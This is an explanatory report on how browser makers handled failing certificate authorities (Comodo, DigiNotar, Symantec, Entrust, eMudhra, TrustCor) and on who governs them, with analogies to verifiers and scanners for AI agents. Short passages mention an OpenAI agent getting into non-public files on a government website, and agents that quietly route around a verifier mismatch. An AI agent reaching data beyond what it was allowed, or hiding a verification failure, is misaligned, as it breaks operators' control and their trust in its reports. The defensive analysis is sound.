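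Comodo could give browser makers a complete list of its nine fraudulent certificates, which DigiNotar never could. This mattered more than the small number of certificates, since a single DigiNotar certificate did nearly all the known damage in Iran. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) states that the attacker did not reach its central systems or its keys, so browser makers could block those nine and have some confidence that there were no others.

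Comodo's size may also have helped it. The nine certificates were issued directly from one of its root certificates, without an intermediate, so browser makers could only block those nine or reject everything under that root. Because Comodo was a large CA, rejecting the root would have cut off many legitimate websites. But these two cases can't show how much size mattered, because a small CA that had contained its break-in equally well might also have survived.

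Comodo's partners remained a weak point. Comodo blocked an intrusion into another reseller's account on 26 March, and *Comodo Inspires No Confidence as Hacker Compromises Two More Accounts* (Rashid, 2011) reported a further intrusion, which Comodo later attributed to a reseller's login error. Even if Comodo was right about the error, browser makers still trusted a company that attackers had targeted twice in two weeks.

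### The weakest verifier

Google had not asked DigiNotar for a certificate, but browsers normally accept a certificate for any website from any CA in their root store. *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, noted that hundreds of companies worldwide could issue certificates. Even a website owner who chose a careful CA was still exposed to failures at the others.

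The risk of a serious break-in grows with the number of verifiers. Suppose each verifier has a 1% chance of one each year, independently of the others. With five verifiers, the chance that at least one has a serious break-in that year is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. With 100, it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Attackers can also look for the easiest target. On one of DigiNotar's servers, Fox-IT found a signature that investigators had also seen after the Comodo attack, which suggests that the same person attacked Comodo and then DigiNotar.

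An agent platform has this problem if it accepts an approval from any verifier on a long list. If the importer's agent accepts a payment company's credential from any of 100 bodies, a criminal needs to deceive or break into only one of them. If the platform required approval from one particular body, a break-in at any of the other 99 would not matter, but a break-in at that one would still be enough.

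Pinning offers some protection without shortening the list. The agent could remember which certificate authority vouched for the payment company last time, and hold the payment if a different one did so now. This doesn't protect a first payment, and it produces false alarms when a company changes authority for good reasons. In September 2011, it would have flagged every Dutch organisation replacing its DigiNotar certificates.

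### Detecting a bad verifier and replacing it

Chrome's check worked because it did not depend on DigiNotar. A second query to DigiNotar's own status service returned the same wrong answer. An agent that doubts a verdict should likewise compare it with information from another source, such as the account number that a supplier gave the importer by phone.

The discovery also depended on a person who noticed the warning and posted it. An agent that encounters a mismatch might try another route and finish its task, and nobody would learn that a verifier had failed. Platforms could have agents report such mismatches automatically. Verifiers could also look for warning signs. DigiNotar's status service had received hundreds of thousands of queries about a certificate missing from the company's records, and Fox-IT recommended that CAs monitor for queries about certificates they have no record of.

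After a break-in, a verifier needs to work out which of its verdicts are forged. DigiNotar could not do this because the intruder had been able to alter its logs, so even its genuine certificates could no longer be trusted. A skill scanner that sent a copy of every verdict to a separate organisation could use those copies to identify the forged verdicts and withdraw only those. Certificate Transparency, which browser makers later adopted, similarly records website certificates in public logs.

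A bad verifier is easier to remove quickly if its customers can manage without it. The Dutch government asked for a week's delay because essential services had no immediate substitute. An operator whose agents all depend on one scanner would have the same reason to ask a platform to keep accepting that scanner, even after learning of a break-in. The importer could avoid this by listing which tasks rely on which verifier and testing a backup in advance. For tasks with no substitute, it could decide beforehand which payments a person would check by hand.

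## Symantec and Entrust: withdrawing trust from a large certificate authority

Browser makers dropped DigiNotar soon after its break-in became public, but the Dutch government asked Microsoft to wait, even though DigiNotar was a small certificate authority (CA). Dropping a large CA is much harder. Browsers start showing a security warning to visitors of every website that uses its certificates, and the websites' owners, who did nothing wrong, lose business until they install certificates from another CA. Some visitors will blame the browser and switch to another. A large CA can therefore break the rules, expecting that browser makers won't dare to remove it.

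Symantec, an American security company, was the hardest case. It owned the VeriSign, Thawte, GeoTrust and RapidSSL brands, which accounted for roughly a third of the web's certificates in 2015. Google took 19 months to withdraw trust from it, and a competitor took over its customers. Google used a gentler method for Entrust in 2024, in which Chrome rejects only certificates that a certificate authority issues after a set date.

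### Test certificates for other people's websites

In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, which Symantec owned, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec dismissed the staff responsible and reported 23 test certificates, which it said had never left its control. Google then found more after a few minutes of searching public logs. Symantec investigated again and reported another 164 certificates for other people's domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

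Google's penalty was mild. It required Symantec to record all its new certificates in public logs from 1 June 2016. In December 2015, Google also announced that it would drop one old Symantec root, because Symantec had decided that the root would no longer follow the industry's common rules. *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* (Sleevi, 2015) called this an "unacceptable risk". Because Symantec itself had chosen to stop following the rules for that root, the removal did not show whether Google would act against Symantec's main business.

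### Checks that Symantec had delegated

*Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that in January 2017 more Symantec certificates were found for domains whose owners had not asked for them. The investigation led to partner companies, such as CrossCert in South Korea. Symantec let these partners check applicants and issue certificates that browsers accepted as Symantec's own. According to CIO Dive, Google found that a lack of oversight of the partners had led to "security deficiencies".

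Symantec was therefore a verifier that relied on other verifiers. Browsers accepted its signature as proof that somebody had checked the applicant, and Symantec assumed that its partners had done so. A visitor to a website had no practical way to learn that CrossCert had made the check, let alone how carefully. Comodo's break-in had also come through a partner, but an attacker had taken over that partner's account, whereas Symantec's partners issued improper certificates without any attack.

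In March 2017, after a two-month investigation, Google put the number of improperly issued certificates at 30,000 or more, according to CircleID (2017). Symantec said it was 127. Symantec counted only certificates that someone had specifically identified as improper, so its figure is the better estimate of proven errors. Google counted those that Symantec's partners had handled over several years. Most of these probably named the right owner, but nobody could show that the partners had checked them properly, so a browser could not tell the good ones from the bad. Google's figure therefore better describes how many certificates were in doubt.

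### A removal in stages

Google first planned to make Symantec's customers replace their certificates gradually. Under the schedule reproduced in Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017), Chrome 59 would accept Symantec certificates with a lifetime of up to 33 months, and later versions would lower the limit until it reached nine months in Chrome 64. For at least a year, Chrome would also treat Symantec's Extended Validation certificates, its most expensive kind, like ordinary certificates.

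Symantec objected strongly, and the plan changed. *Official* (2017), an article by the certificate reseller The SSL Store, dates the final agreement to July 2017. Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates* (2017) reports that Google would allow "reasonable time" for an independent partner to take over issuing certificates while Symantec rebuilt its systems. Symantec instead sold the whole certificate business to DigiCert, which began issuing replacements from its own systems in December 2017.

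Chrome 66, released in April 2018, rejected Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when the logging requirement began. In October, Chrome 70 rejected the remaining certificates from Symantec's old systems. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned website owners that their sites would break if they did nothing. Even so, Mozilla postponed the final step of its own withdrawal of trust that October because more than 1% of the million most popular sites were still using Symantec certificates, a year and a half after Google's first proposal.

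Symantec's sale of its certificate business to DigiCert made the removal possible because DigiCert kept the customers and took over the checking. The sale also made DigiCert bigger. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, formerly Comodo, and a Spanish CA that left Chrome's list in 2026 now sends its customers to DigiCert. Each removal can leave the web more dependent on the large CAs that remain, which makes them harder to remove.

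### Entrust and the dated cut-off

*Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) reports that Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, had been in trouble with Mozilla and other browser makers since 2020. Many of its mistakes were technical. In one case it issued about 26,000 certificates that lacked a required link to its policies. The omission endangered nobody, but the rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates. It took far longer, citing the disruption to customers.

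Google announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) lists nine kinds of failure, with 36 references to the public record. Entrust had broken the rules, in some cases knowingly. It had reported incidents late or incompletely, misunderstood their causes, blamed others and failed to keep its promises. Browser makers and outsiders had asked Entrust for a report on how it would improve. They found the first report inadequate, and Entrust gave them a second. Google judged the second "superficially improved" and too similar to promises that Entrust had made and broken over the previous six years.

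Chrome would reject any Entrust certificate first logged after 11 November 2024. Certificates logged by that date would keep working until they expired. Chrome checks the date using a timestamp from a public log, so a CA can't evade the deadline by backdating a certificate. Google originally chose 31 October but moved the date to match a Chrome release.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) gave website owners a command for testing whether their sites would still work. Companies could also override the decision on their own computers, for instance to keep an internal network running. Google pointed out that an owner could delay the problem by getting a new Entrust certificate just before the deadline. A certificate issued on the last day with the maximum lifetime of 398 days would have lasted until 14 December 2025.

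Distrusting only new certificates largely avoids the dilemma that a large CA creates. No existing customer's site broke when the change took effect, but Entrust could no longer sell a certificate that worked in Chrome by default. Google could therefore carry out the threat with much less disruption to its own users. However, browsers keep accepting the CA's old certificates for months, so the method is better suited to a CA that has behaved poorly than to one whose certificates may be false.

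### Removals in 2025 and 2026

Google used the same method the following year against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It announced on 30 May 2025 that Chrome would reject certificates they issued after 31 July. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) refers to "patterns of concerning behavior" over the previous year, compliance failures and unmet promises, but does not list them individually as the Entrust notice did. The names Google told website owners to look for included that of Taiwan's cabinet, so the decision also affected government certificates. Both CAs still had to follow Chrome's rules in the meantime, and the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that Chrome could remove them sooner if they did not. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* described the news as no surprise,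 because some CAs keep failing in the same way.

In October 2026 browser makers faced a more urgent problem at eMudhra, an Indian CA whose customers included the country's income-tax portal. The company had created eight intermediate keys in April 2025 with so little randomness that anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. An attacker could then have issued a certificate for any website. The incident page *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reports that a researcher called Wayne proved the keys were compromised by signing a message with all eight. Reuters' *India's eMudhra exits website security business after flaws trigger global alarm* (2026) reports that the flaw went unnoticed for 18 months, despite two rounds of audits.

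Nobody proposed exempting certificates signed with those keys. Google received the report on the evening of 17 October and, without a browser update, used its list of blocked certificates to reject anything signed with them, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Mozilla blocked the eight certificates within three hours of receiving its own report.

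Three days later Mozilla also removed the root above the affected intermediates from the list it shares with other software. Jackson, in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, explained that Firefox did not need the removal, but that other programs use Mozilla's list and cannot block individual intermediates. The removal would make some legitimate servers unreachable for users of those programs. Chrome dropped the same root. eMudhra maintained that it had issued no customer certificates from the affected intermediates, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). Yet it first estimated that customers would still have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). Users told Mozilla that some Indian government sites, including the one where small businesses register,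 no longer loaded.

Google set a cut-off date of 16 November for eMudhra's other root. It had no proof that this root was unsafe, but it put the burden of proof on the CA. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) said that eMudhra had not answered questions about how it handled keys, or convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. By then eMudhra (2026) had announced that it would leave the website certificate business. That business brought in only about 1% of its revenue, but Reuters reports that its shares fell 40%.

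Software other than browsers took longer to fix. Apple had blocked the bad certificates on its devices by 19 October but did not fix curl, git and other command-line tools on Macs until 9 November, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). AI agents often use these tools to fetch web pages and code, so an agent could have stayed exposed for three weeks after its owner's browser was safe.

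### How browser makers reach a decision

Browser makers now handle most disputes with a procedure that came out of these cases, although they reverse the order in an emergency like eMudhra's. Firmaprofesional, a small Spanish CA, went through much of this procedure in 2026. Chrome had begun to require that a root used for websites serve no other purpose, but Firmaprofesional's root also supported services such as digital signatures.

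1. The CA files a public incident report. Firmaprofesional published a preliminary one three days after Google notified it of the breach. The full report, by clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, gives a timeline, the cause, the affected certificates and even a list of ways in which the company "got lucky". It admits that the company left three messages from Google about the policy unanswered, yet twice confirmed that it intended to comply.
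2. Anyone can ask questions or add evidence. The public record of the eMudhra case, Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026), had 124 followers, and Wayne supplied several of its files.
3. The CA promises specific remedies, with dates, and reports whether it has carried them out. Firmaprofesional promised to move its website customers to DigiCert by 31 August and did so.
4. Each browser maker considers the CA's whole record. One mistake rarely leads to removal. Google gave most weight to whether Entrust had learned from earlier incidents.
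5. If the browser maker loses confidence, it announces a cut-off date, and existing certificates normally remain valid until they expire.

Firmaprofesional accepted a cut-off of 30 September without asking for an exemption. It still had 948 unexpired website certificates from its old system, and in its report it listed being able to let them expire as one of the ways it had been lucky.

Public reports let outsiders compare what a CA promises with what it did last time. DigiCert (2024), a competitor of Entrust's, adds that the CA should help others learn from the mistake. But outsiders can judge a CA only on problems that have come to light. eMudhra had already filed a report about publishing details of some certificates late (naveen.ml, *eMudhra emSign PKI Services*). Mozilla's tracker listed that problem as fixed while the eight weak keys were still in place.

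The time that customers had to prepare varied widely:

| CA | From announcement to cut-off | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec (2017–18) | 13 months to the first stage, 19 to the last | Rejected in two stages |
| Entrust (2024) | Four and a half months | Valid until they expire |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | Two months | Valid until they expire |
| Firmaprofesional (2026) | Under three months | Valid until they expire |
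| eMudhra, root above the weak keys (2026) | None | Rejected |
| eMudhra, other root (2026) | Under four weeks | Valid in Chrome until they expire |

Google has given less notice since Symantec, but the later CAs were also smaller, so the table doesn't show that Google could remove a CA of Symantec's size in two months today.

### The objections

CAs have argued that removal punishes the wrong people. Symantec's customers had to replace certificates that were mostly correct. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reports that Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, told customers that their certificates were secure and that there had been "no security implications". He may have been right, since Google's list of Entrust's failures does not mention an attack on anyone. But Google's case was about future risk. A CA that takes weeks to revoke harmless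 faulty certificates may be just as slow with a dangerous one, and any CA in the root store can issue a trusted certificate for any website. The dated cut-off also partly answers the complaint about customers, because it gives them time to move to another CA.

Symantec also said that Google had singled it out for mistakes similar to those other CAs had made. Google replied, as it later did with Entrust, that it judges a CA's pattern of incidents rather than any single one. That is reasonable, but Google does not publish how many breaches would lead to removal, so a CA cannot know how close it is to being removed.

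Google's stated test is whether a CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it. A CA that serves millions of sites offers much more value than one that serves a few thousand, so the test could lead Google to tolerate more from a large CA than from a small one. That would be the opposite of the uneven treatment Symantec complained about.

The same rule can affect certificate authorities unequally. The requirement that led to Firmaprofesional losing its place also led Chrome to retire three of DigiCert's roots on 1 July 2026, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026). In both cases, certificates issued before that date stayed valid. But DigiCert had other roots that Chrome accepted, so it could keep selling certificates, including to Firmaprofesional's customers.

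### A cut-off for an agent's verifier

Suppose 5,000 operators rely on one skill scanner, and an agent platform concludes that the scanner no longer checks skills carefully. If the platform rejects all the scanner's clearances at once, thousands of agents may stop working. If it copies Chrome, it rejects only the clearances issued after, say, 1 March, so the importer's invoice skill, cleared in February, keeps running.

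Continuing to trust past approvals makes more sense for certificates than for safety verdicts. Google objected to how Entrust handled mistakes, so there was little reason to think its existing certificates named the wrong owners. A scanner is more likely to lose trust for approving malicious skills, which casts doubt on its other approvals. That is closer to the Symantec case, in which Google also stopped trusting old certificates.

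Old certificates also expire on their own. Under the current limit of 200 days, the last eMudhra certificate issued before the November cut-off will expire by early June 2027, and from 2029 the limit will be 47 days. A scanner's clearance may have no expiry date. If the scanner wrongly cleared a skill that steals passwords, rejecting only clearances issued after a cut-off date would leave that skill in use indefinitely.

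Software updates cause a further problem. If a clearance covers one exact version, the cut-off affects the importer at the skill's next update, which could come on 2 March. The importer must then either install unchecked code or keep an old version that may lack security fixes. Clearing the skill by name is worse, because a distrusted scanner's verdict would still cover code the scanner never examined. An attacker could wait for the cut-off and then add malicious code to a skill cleared earlier.

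A platform would therefore need to recheck old verdicts, which is in one respect easier than replacing certificates. Symantec's removal took a long time because each website's owner had to install a replacement. A platform that keeps copies of the skills can have another scanner examine them without waiting for any operator, much as ClawHub used to rescan every active skill daily.

A new scanner may disagree with the old one about harmless skills. On ClawHub, the other two scanners flagged nearly half the skills that VirusTotal had not flagged, and almost none of those were malicious. A platform that replaced VirusTotal with the other two and blocked everything they flagged would disable all of these skills and catch almost no additional malicious ones. It would do better to choose a replacement that looks for the same kind of threat, and to have people review disagreements about the skills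 with the most access.

The platform could also decide how long an old clearance lasts by how much damage the skill could do. It could immediately block any skill already known to be malicious, as browsers did with eMudhra's keys. Skills that can send money or read passwords could keep their old clearance for a few days while the new scanner checks them, and a skill that only converts dates could keep it for months. An operator that can't wait could override the block, as companies can in Chrome, but the platform should record who did so and for which version.

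None of this helps with a verifier that judges tool calls as they happen, like those connected to Copilot Studio, because there are no earlier verdicts that the platform can keep accepting. Entrust's customers had more than four months' notice and could then use their existing certificates until they expired, but customers of a live verifier would have only the notice. On the day the platform stops accepting the verifier's verdicts, every agent that still depends on it either runs unchecked or stops. Operators would need to connect a replacement before that date and run both for a while to see which ordinary payments the new one blocks.

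## Who decides which verifiers count: browser root stores, TrustCor and Europe's Article 45

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft keep the most important root stores, and each runs a root programme that decides which certificate authorities (CAs) to include. A CA that one of them leaves out can still issue certificates, but few website owners will pay for certificates that set off warnings for that company's users. These four organisations govern CAs because CAs need to reach the organisations' users, not because any law gave them the job.

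In 2022 Mozilla, Microsoft and Google used this power against TrustCor, a CA that nobody had caught issuing a false certificate. The European Union has since passed a law that limits what browser makers can do to CAs that European states supervise. Nobody has yet settled who should choose the verifiers for AI agents.

### Getting onto the list

Version 3.1 of the root store policy took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). A CA that wants Firefox to trust its website certificates goes through roughly these steps:

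1. It files a request in the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several root programmes share. It includes a report from an auditor who watched it create its root key, no more than five years earlier.
2. It shows that auditors have covered the key without a gap since its creation, and that it can issue certificates automatically.
3. Mozilla checks the documents and opens a public discussion, where anyone can object.
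4. Mozilla decides, based on the risk to typical users of its software. It charges no fee, but Mozilla is "under no obligation to explain" its decision.

Admission to a root store can be slow. Ben Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 30 requests in March 2026, of which 25 were still in the first two stages and one was in public discussion. Apple (2026) normally adds roots only twice a year, in spring and autumn. If Google changes its policy while an application is pending, the CA must show that it meets the new version too, according to Google's *Apply for inclusion* (2025).

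Once admitted, a CA needs a full audit every year. The auditor applies either the WebTrust criteria or the standards of ETSI, a European standards institute. CPA Canada, an accountancy body, enrols the WebTrust auditors. Mozilla accepts either kind of audit, while Google Chrome accepts ETSI audits only "on a discretionary basis". The CA hires the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Mozilla can partly remedy this by rejecting an audit and making the CA pay for a new one from a different auditor.

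Audits have still missed serious faults. DigiNotar passed one three months before its break-in, and auditors overlooked eMudhra's weak keys in two rounds of audits. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, Mozilla will require a second, more detailed report that describes each test and its date, scope and results. Such a report might have shown DigiNotar's supervisors that nobody had checked whether one password opened every CA server. But Mozilla will treat the reports as confidential and allow CAs to black out sensitive parts, so website owners and independent researchers will not be able to check them.

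CCADB (2026) requires CAs to disclose information about themselves in a shared database and keep it current. Under Mozilla's rules, a CA must list each new intermediate certificate there within seven days and before anyone uses it to issue certificates. Browser makers can then see which other companies a CA has given the power to issue certificates.

### Common rules and separate decisions

The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements set common rules on matters such as how to check that an applicant controls a domain and how quickly to revoke a bad certificate. No single organisation can grant an exception to them, and Google says this applies to it too.

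Each browser maker can then add its own rules without a vote. Mozilla's policy takes precedence where it conflicts with the common rules. From September 2027, Chrome will keep at most two roots for each CA owner. The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional lost its place in Chrome's root store this year because of Chrome's rule on single-purpose roots. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* allow Microsoft to tell a CA to revoke a certificate. The CA has 24 hours to comply or ask for an exception, and another 24 hours to revoke the certificate if Microsoft refuses.

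Even small breaches of these private rules go on the public record. From 15 June 2026, Chrome required every CA's policy document to state that the CA follows Chrome's policy. Let's Encrypt (2026) knew about the deadline but forgot to add the statement, then filed an incident report about the omission.

A CA must therefore meet the common rules, but doing so doesn't guarantee it a place. Mozilla can remove a CA "at any time and for any reason". A CA that objects can appeal within Mozilla to a committee of Firefox's technical leaders, whose decision is final.

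### TrustCor

On 8 November 2022 Joel Reardon, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, posted *concerns about Trustcor* on Mozilla's public forum. Reardon and other researchers had earlier found that Measurement Systems, a Panamanian company, supplied Android app developers with ready-made code that secretly tracked the apps' users. Reardon (2022) reported that TrustCor had registered in Panama within a month of Measurement Systems and had the same corporate officers. Reardon also traced links from Measurement Systems to Packet Forensics, a company that sells products for lawful interception. TrustCor denied any relationship with Packet Forensics.

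TrustCor also ran an encrypted email service called MsgSafe. Serge Egelman, who worked with Reardon, found the tracking code in a test version of MsgSafe's Android app. The code was readable there, but in every other app the researchers had examined, it was scrambled to hide how it worked. TrustCor replied that a contractor had added the code without permission, that the company had abandoned the app years earlier, and that the contractor never had access to the CA's systems.

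Reardon stressed that there was no evidence of TrustCor issuing a bad certificate, but could check only the public logs of website certificates. TrustCor was also trusted for email certificates, and Reardon knew of no comparable logs for those.

About two hours after Reardon's post, Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied with questions about ownership, a deadline of 22 November, and a list of what Mozilla might do. If TrustCor could show that the concerns were unfounded, it would stay in Mozilla's root store. If they were well founded but TrustCor had not misused certificates, Mozilla would reject its new certificates, let the old ones expire and then remove it. If TrustCor had misused certificates or backdated them, Mozilla would remove it sooner.

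TrustCor's representative, Rachel McPherson, responded by questioning the researchers' motives and calling the company's legal structure too complicated for a public discussion. McPherson added that it wouldn't matter if the devil owned the company, because it kept its owners out of its operations. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had not thought most of the original concerns were grounds for removal, but wrote that these replies had left no trust in the company. Valsorda also tested MsgSafe, whose home page claimed that it could not read users' email. Valsorda reset a forgotten password using only a recovery address and could still open an old message, so the service must have been able to read it.

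On 30 November Mozilla chose the middle option and stopped accepting new TrustCor certificates. It concluded that TrustCor and Measurement Systems had shared officers until at least 2021, and TrustCor had not disputed this. IT Brew's *Mozilla Microsoft ditch root certificate authority under cloud of suspicion* (2022) quotes Wilson's view that a CA must not be "closely tied, through ownership and operation," to a company that distributes malware. McPherson said TrustCor was "incredibly disappointed".

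Microsoft set its own cut-off at 1 November, according to gHacks' *Mozilla and Microsoft distrust TrustCor root certificates in their browsers*. That was a week before Reardon's post, so TrustCor had no chance to issue certificates ahead of the deadline. Google (2023) announced on 15 December that Chrome would drop TrustCor too, because Google had lost confidence in the company's ability to uphold security and privacy on the web.

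### Does a CA deserve due process?

The case for removal is that a place in the root store is a permission that a CA must keep earning. Watson Ladd, who took part in the discussion, argued that obeying a narrow set of rules has never been enough to create trust. A CA can issue a certificate for any website, and someone who uses a false one against a few chosen people may never be caught. If browser makers wait for proof of abuse, they may act only after the harm, as they did with DigiNotar. TrustCor also offered little benefit to justify the risk. It appeared to have one main customer for website certificates, and its statement of its value to Mozilla's users relied heavily on MsgSafe.

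The objection is that TrustCor lost its business without breaking a written rule on issuing certificates. Dimitris Zacharopoulos, who had worked with TrustCor's staff on the CA/Browser Forum's security rules, said that they had pushed for stricter standards and that the company had handled four earlier incidents properly. Zacharopoulos asked for a summary that separated the specific accusations from the personal attacks. Matthew Hardeman, another participant, argued that root programmes would keep facing subjective decisions like this one until they required CAs to be open about who controlled them.

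Mozilla had earlier faced a similar decision about DarkMatter, a security company from the United Arab Emirates. SecurityWeek quotes Wayne Thayer, then at Mozilla, who saw "solid arguments on both sides" but recommended refusing the company because trusting it was a significant risk to users. As with TrustCor, Mozilla was judging what the CA might do.

Removing TrustCor was reasonable, because wrongly removing it would put one company out of business, while wrongly keeping it could expose anyone who used the web. The procedure still had to be fair, and Mozilla's was better than its own rules required. Mozilla asked specific questions, set out the possible outcomes in advance and published its reasons. The weakness was that Mozilla also judged the answers and would have heard any appeal.

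Mozilla has since listed, in *CA/Root Inclusion Considerations*, signs that are worrying when several occur together, such as an address that is only a post-office box. The Washington Post had found that TrustCor's postal address was a UPS shop in Toronto. Microsoft requires 120 days' notice before a CA transfers a root to another owner, and Chrome requires at least 30 days' notice of a sale. The latest Mozilla policy calls for a public discussion if a change of ownership creates new risk. In *MRSP 3.1*, Wilson (2026) presented this rule as a way to make such decisions more consistent, and later reported that CAs had commented on the draft through a survey.

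These rules might not have exposed TrustCor, because a rule about changes depends on the CA to recognise and report them. McPherson said the company had never had a change in control, although it had become employee-owned in 2021.

### Europe's Article 45

If a browser maker's decision is final, a CA's only protection is the law. The EU had its own system for approving CAs under eIDAS, its 2014 regulation on electronic identification. National authorities supervise companies that issue "qualified" certificates, including a kind that confirms which legal entity runs a website. But browsers did not have to accept these certificates, and a company with its government's approval could still fail to get into a root store.

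The European Commission proposed in 2021 that browsers should have to recognise qualified website authentication certificates and show users the website owner's identity. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the text, several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against Article 45. They argued that each member state could approve certificate authorities (CAs) that browsers throughout the EU would have to accept. Browser makers would not be able to add their own security requirements, or remove a CA without the agreement of the state that supervised it. The researchers warned that a government could therefore get a CA under its control to issue a false certificate for any website and use it to read people's traffic, including in other member states. Even if no government did so, a compromised CA could stay trusted across the EU for as long as its supervising state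 took to act.

Microsoft already guards against part of this danger by restricting government-run CAs to websites under government domains, so such a CA cannot vouch for a bank or an email service. The researchers objected that Article 45 would take this kind of decision away from browser makers.

Supporters of Article 45 also had a serious argument, which was that four American organisations decide which European companies can sell website certificates, and three of them reserve a discretion that no European voter or court has approved. A national supervisor acts under a published law, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, a protection TrustCor did not have. Supporters also said that people should be able to see who is behind a website. That benefit is doubtful, because browsers used to display company names for the most expensive certificates but largely stopped in 2019, after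 research suggested that users rarely noticed them. European CAs had a commercial interest in the outcome because they would sell the new certificates.

The final regulation, which took effect in May 2024, still requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the identity they contain. It also bars any mandatory requirements for these certificates beyond its own. But its preamble, which guides how courts read the law, leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure and encrypt web traffic.

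A new Article 45a allows a browser maker to act against a certificate or set of certificates if it has "substantiated concerns" about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must then notify the Commission, the national supervisor, the certificate's owner and the CA. The supervisor investigates and, if it decides that the certificate should remain qualified, asks the browser maker to lift the measures.

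DigiNotar's false certificates and eMudhra's weak keys would clearly meet that test. Entrust is a harder case, since Google objected to years of broken promises rather than a breach. TrustCor probably would not meet it, because Mozilla had no evidence of a breach in its certificate business. On this reading, the law protects CAs from the kind of judgment that removed TrustCor, which leaves users less protected from a CA with dubious owners.

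How much this matters depends on how browsers recognise the certificates. ETSI has specified two methods. In the first, a website uses one certificate for both encryption and legal identity, and the CA that issues it must get into the browser's root store in the usual way. In the second, the site keeps an ordinary certificate for encryption and adds a qualified one that names the owner. The owner signs a statement linking the two, and the browser checks the qualified certificate against the EU's list of approved companies.

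The second method removes most of the danger that the researchers described. A false qualified certificate could make a browser display the wrong company name, but an attacker could not use it alone to intercept traffic. Root programmes still decide which certificate authorities browsers trust for encryption. Under Chrome's February 2026 policy, Google decides which authorities to admit. Mozilla accepts an audit against the standard for qualified website certificates as one way to meet its audit requirement, but passing that audit does not entitle an authority to join.

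The same division could work for agents. A government list could settle identity claims, such as which legal entity runs the payment company that the importer's agent is about to use. The agent platform would still decide whose safety verdicts to accept. A law that forced platforms to accept a state-approved scanner's "clean" verdict would be much more dangerous, because the agent might then run the code.

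### Who chooses the verifiers for agents?

The existing arrangements and proposals give this power to very different people:

| Arrangement | Who admits a verifier | Who can remove it | Who hears complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser root store | Browser maker | Browser maker | Browser maker |
| EU qualified certificates | National supervisor | National supervisor; browser makers can act temporarily | National supervisor and courts |
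| Copilot Studio | Operator's administrator | The same administrator | The operator |
| ClawHub | Marketplace | Marketplace | Marketplace |
| NVIDIA's platform | NVIDIA chooses partners; operators choose tools | The same | Presumably NVIDIA |
| Federated agent CAs | The organisations in the federation | Each organisation, for its own agents | The organisations themselves |
| On-chain registry | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

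An administrator who connects a verifier to Copilot Studio can disconnect it just as easily. This arrangement is the simplest and the easiest to hold to account, because the company that chooses the verifier also suffers if the verifier is bad. But most administrators can't investigate a verifier's owners or past failures the way the researchers investigated TrustCor's. Many operators may also find the same fault without telling one another.

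The ClawHub marketplace chooses scanners for everyone who installs its skills, so it can justify the work of comparing them, and it has already changed the set it uses once this year. A user who distrusts the choice can run another scanner or stop using ClawHub. A scanner company that ClawHub drops, or a developer whose skill it wrongly blocks, has to complain to ClawHub itself.

NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026 with more than 100 partners, including ReversingLabs, the company run by Vuksan. One part, OpenShell, runs each agent in a sealed environment and enforces rules from outside the agent's process. Another, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate hardware that a compromised computer cannot reach. Partners supply tools that plug into the platform, such as ReversingLabs' inspection of software packages.

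This is a sound place to put the controls, but a list of partners can't replace a root store. A company can join a partnership for commercial reasons, and membership doesn't show that its verdicts are reliable. Vuksan also warns that Sentry depends on particular NVIDIA hardware, and that "open" will mean little unless operators can plug in the tools they choose and use equipment they already own. ReversingLabs would benefit from that openness, but so would any operator who wanted to replace a failing verifier.

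Vuksan's other concern is slow disclosure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the agency that runs the site learned of it on 10 September. Root programmes require CAs to report their incidents publicly. An agent platform could require the same of its partners and remove those that hid a failure.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* avoids a central gatekeeper by using federated CAs. Each organisation runs a CA for its own agents, and a group of organisations agree to accept one another's certificates. Each CA can issue certificates only for its own organisation. This fixes the fault that made DigiNotar so dangerous, because a break-in at the payment company's CA could not produce a certificate for the importer's bank.

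The researchers simulated eight organisations and attacked two of them. When a CA issued a certificate for an organisation that was not its own, the agents' models alone stopped 75% of the attempts, and the rule against such certificates stopped all of them. Refusing requests from a partner after trust in it had been withdrawn raised the share of attacks stopped from 37% to 93%. But someone must first notice that the partner is no longer trustworthy, and the simulation did not test how organisations would detect this.

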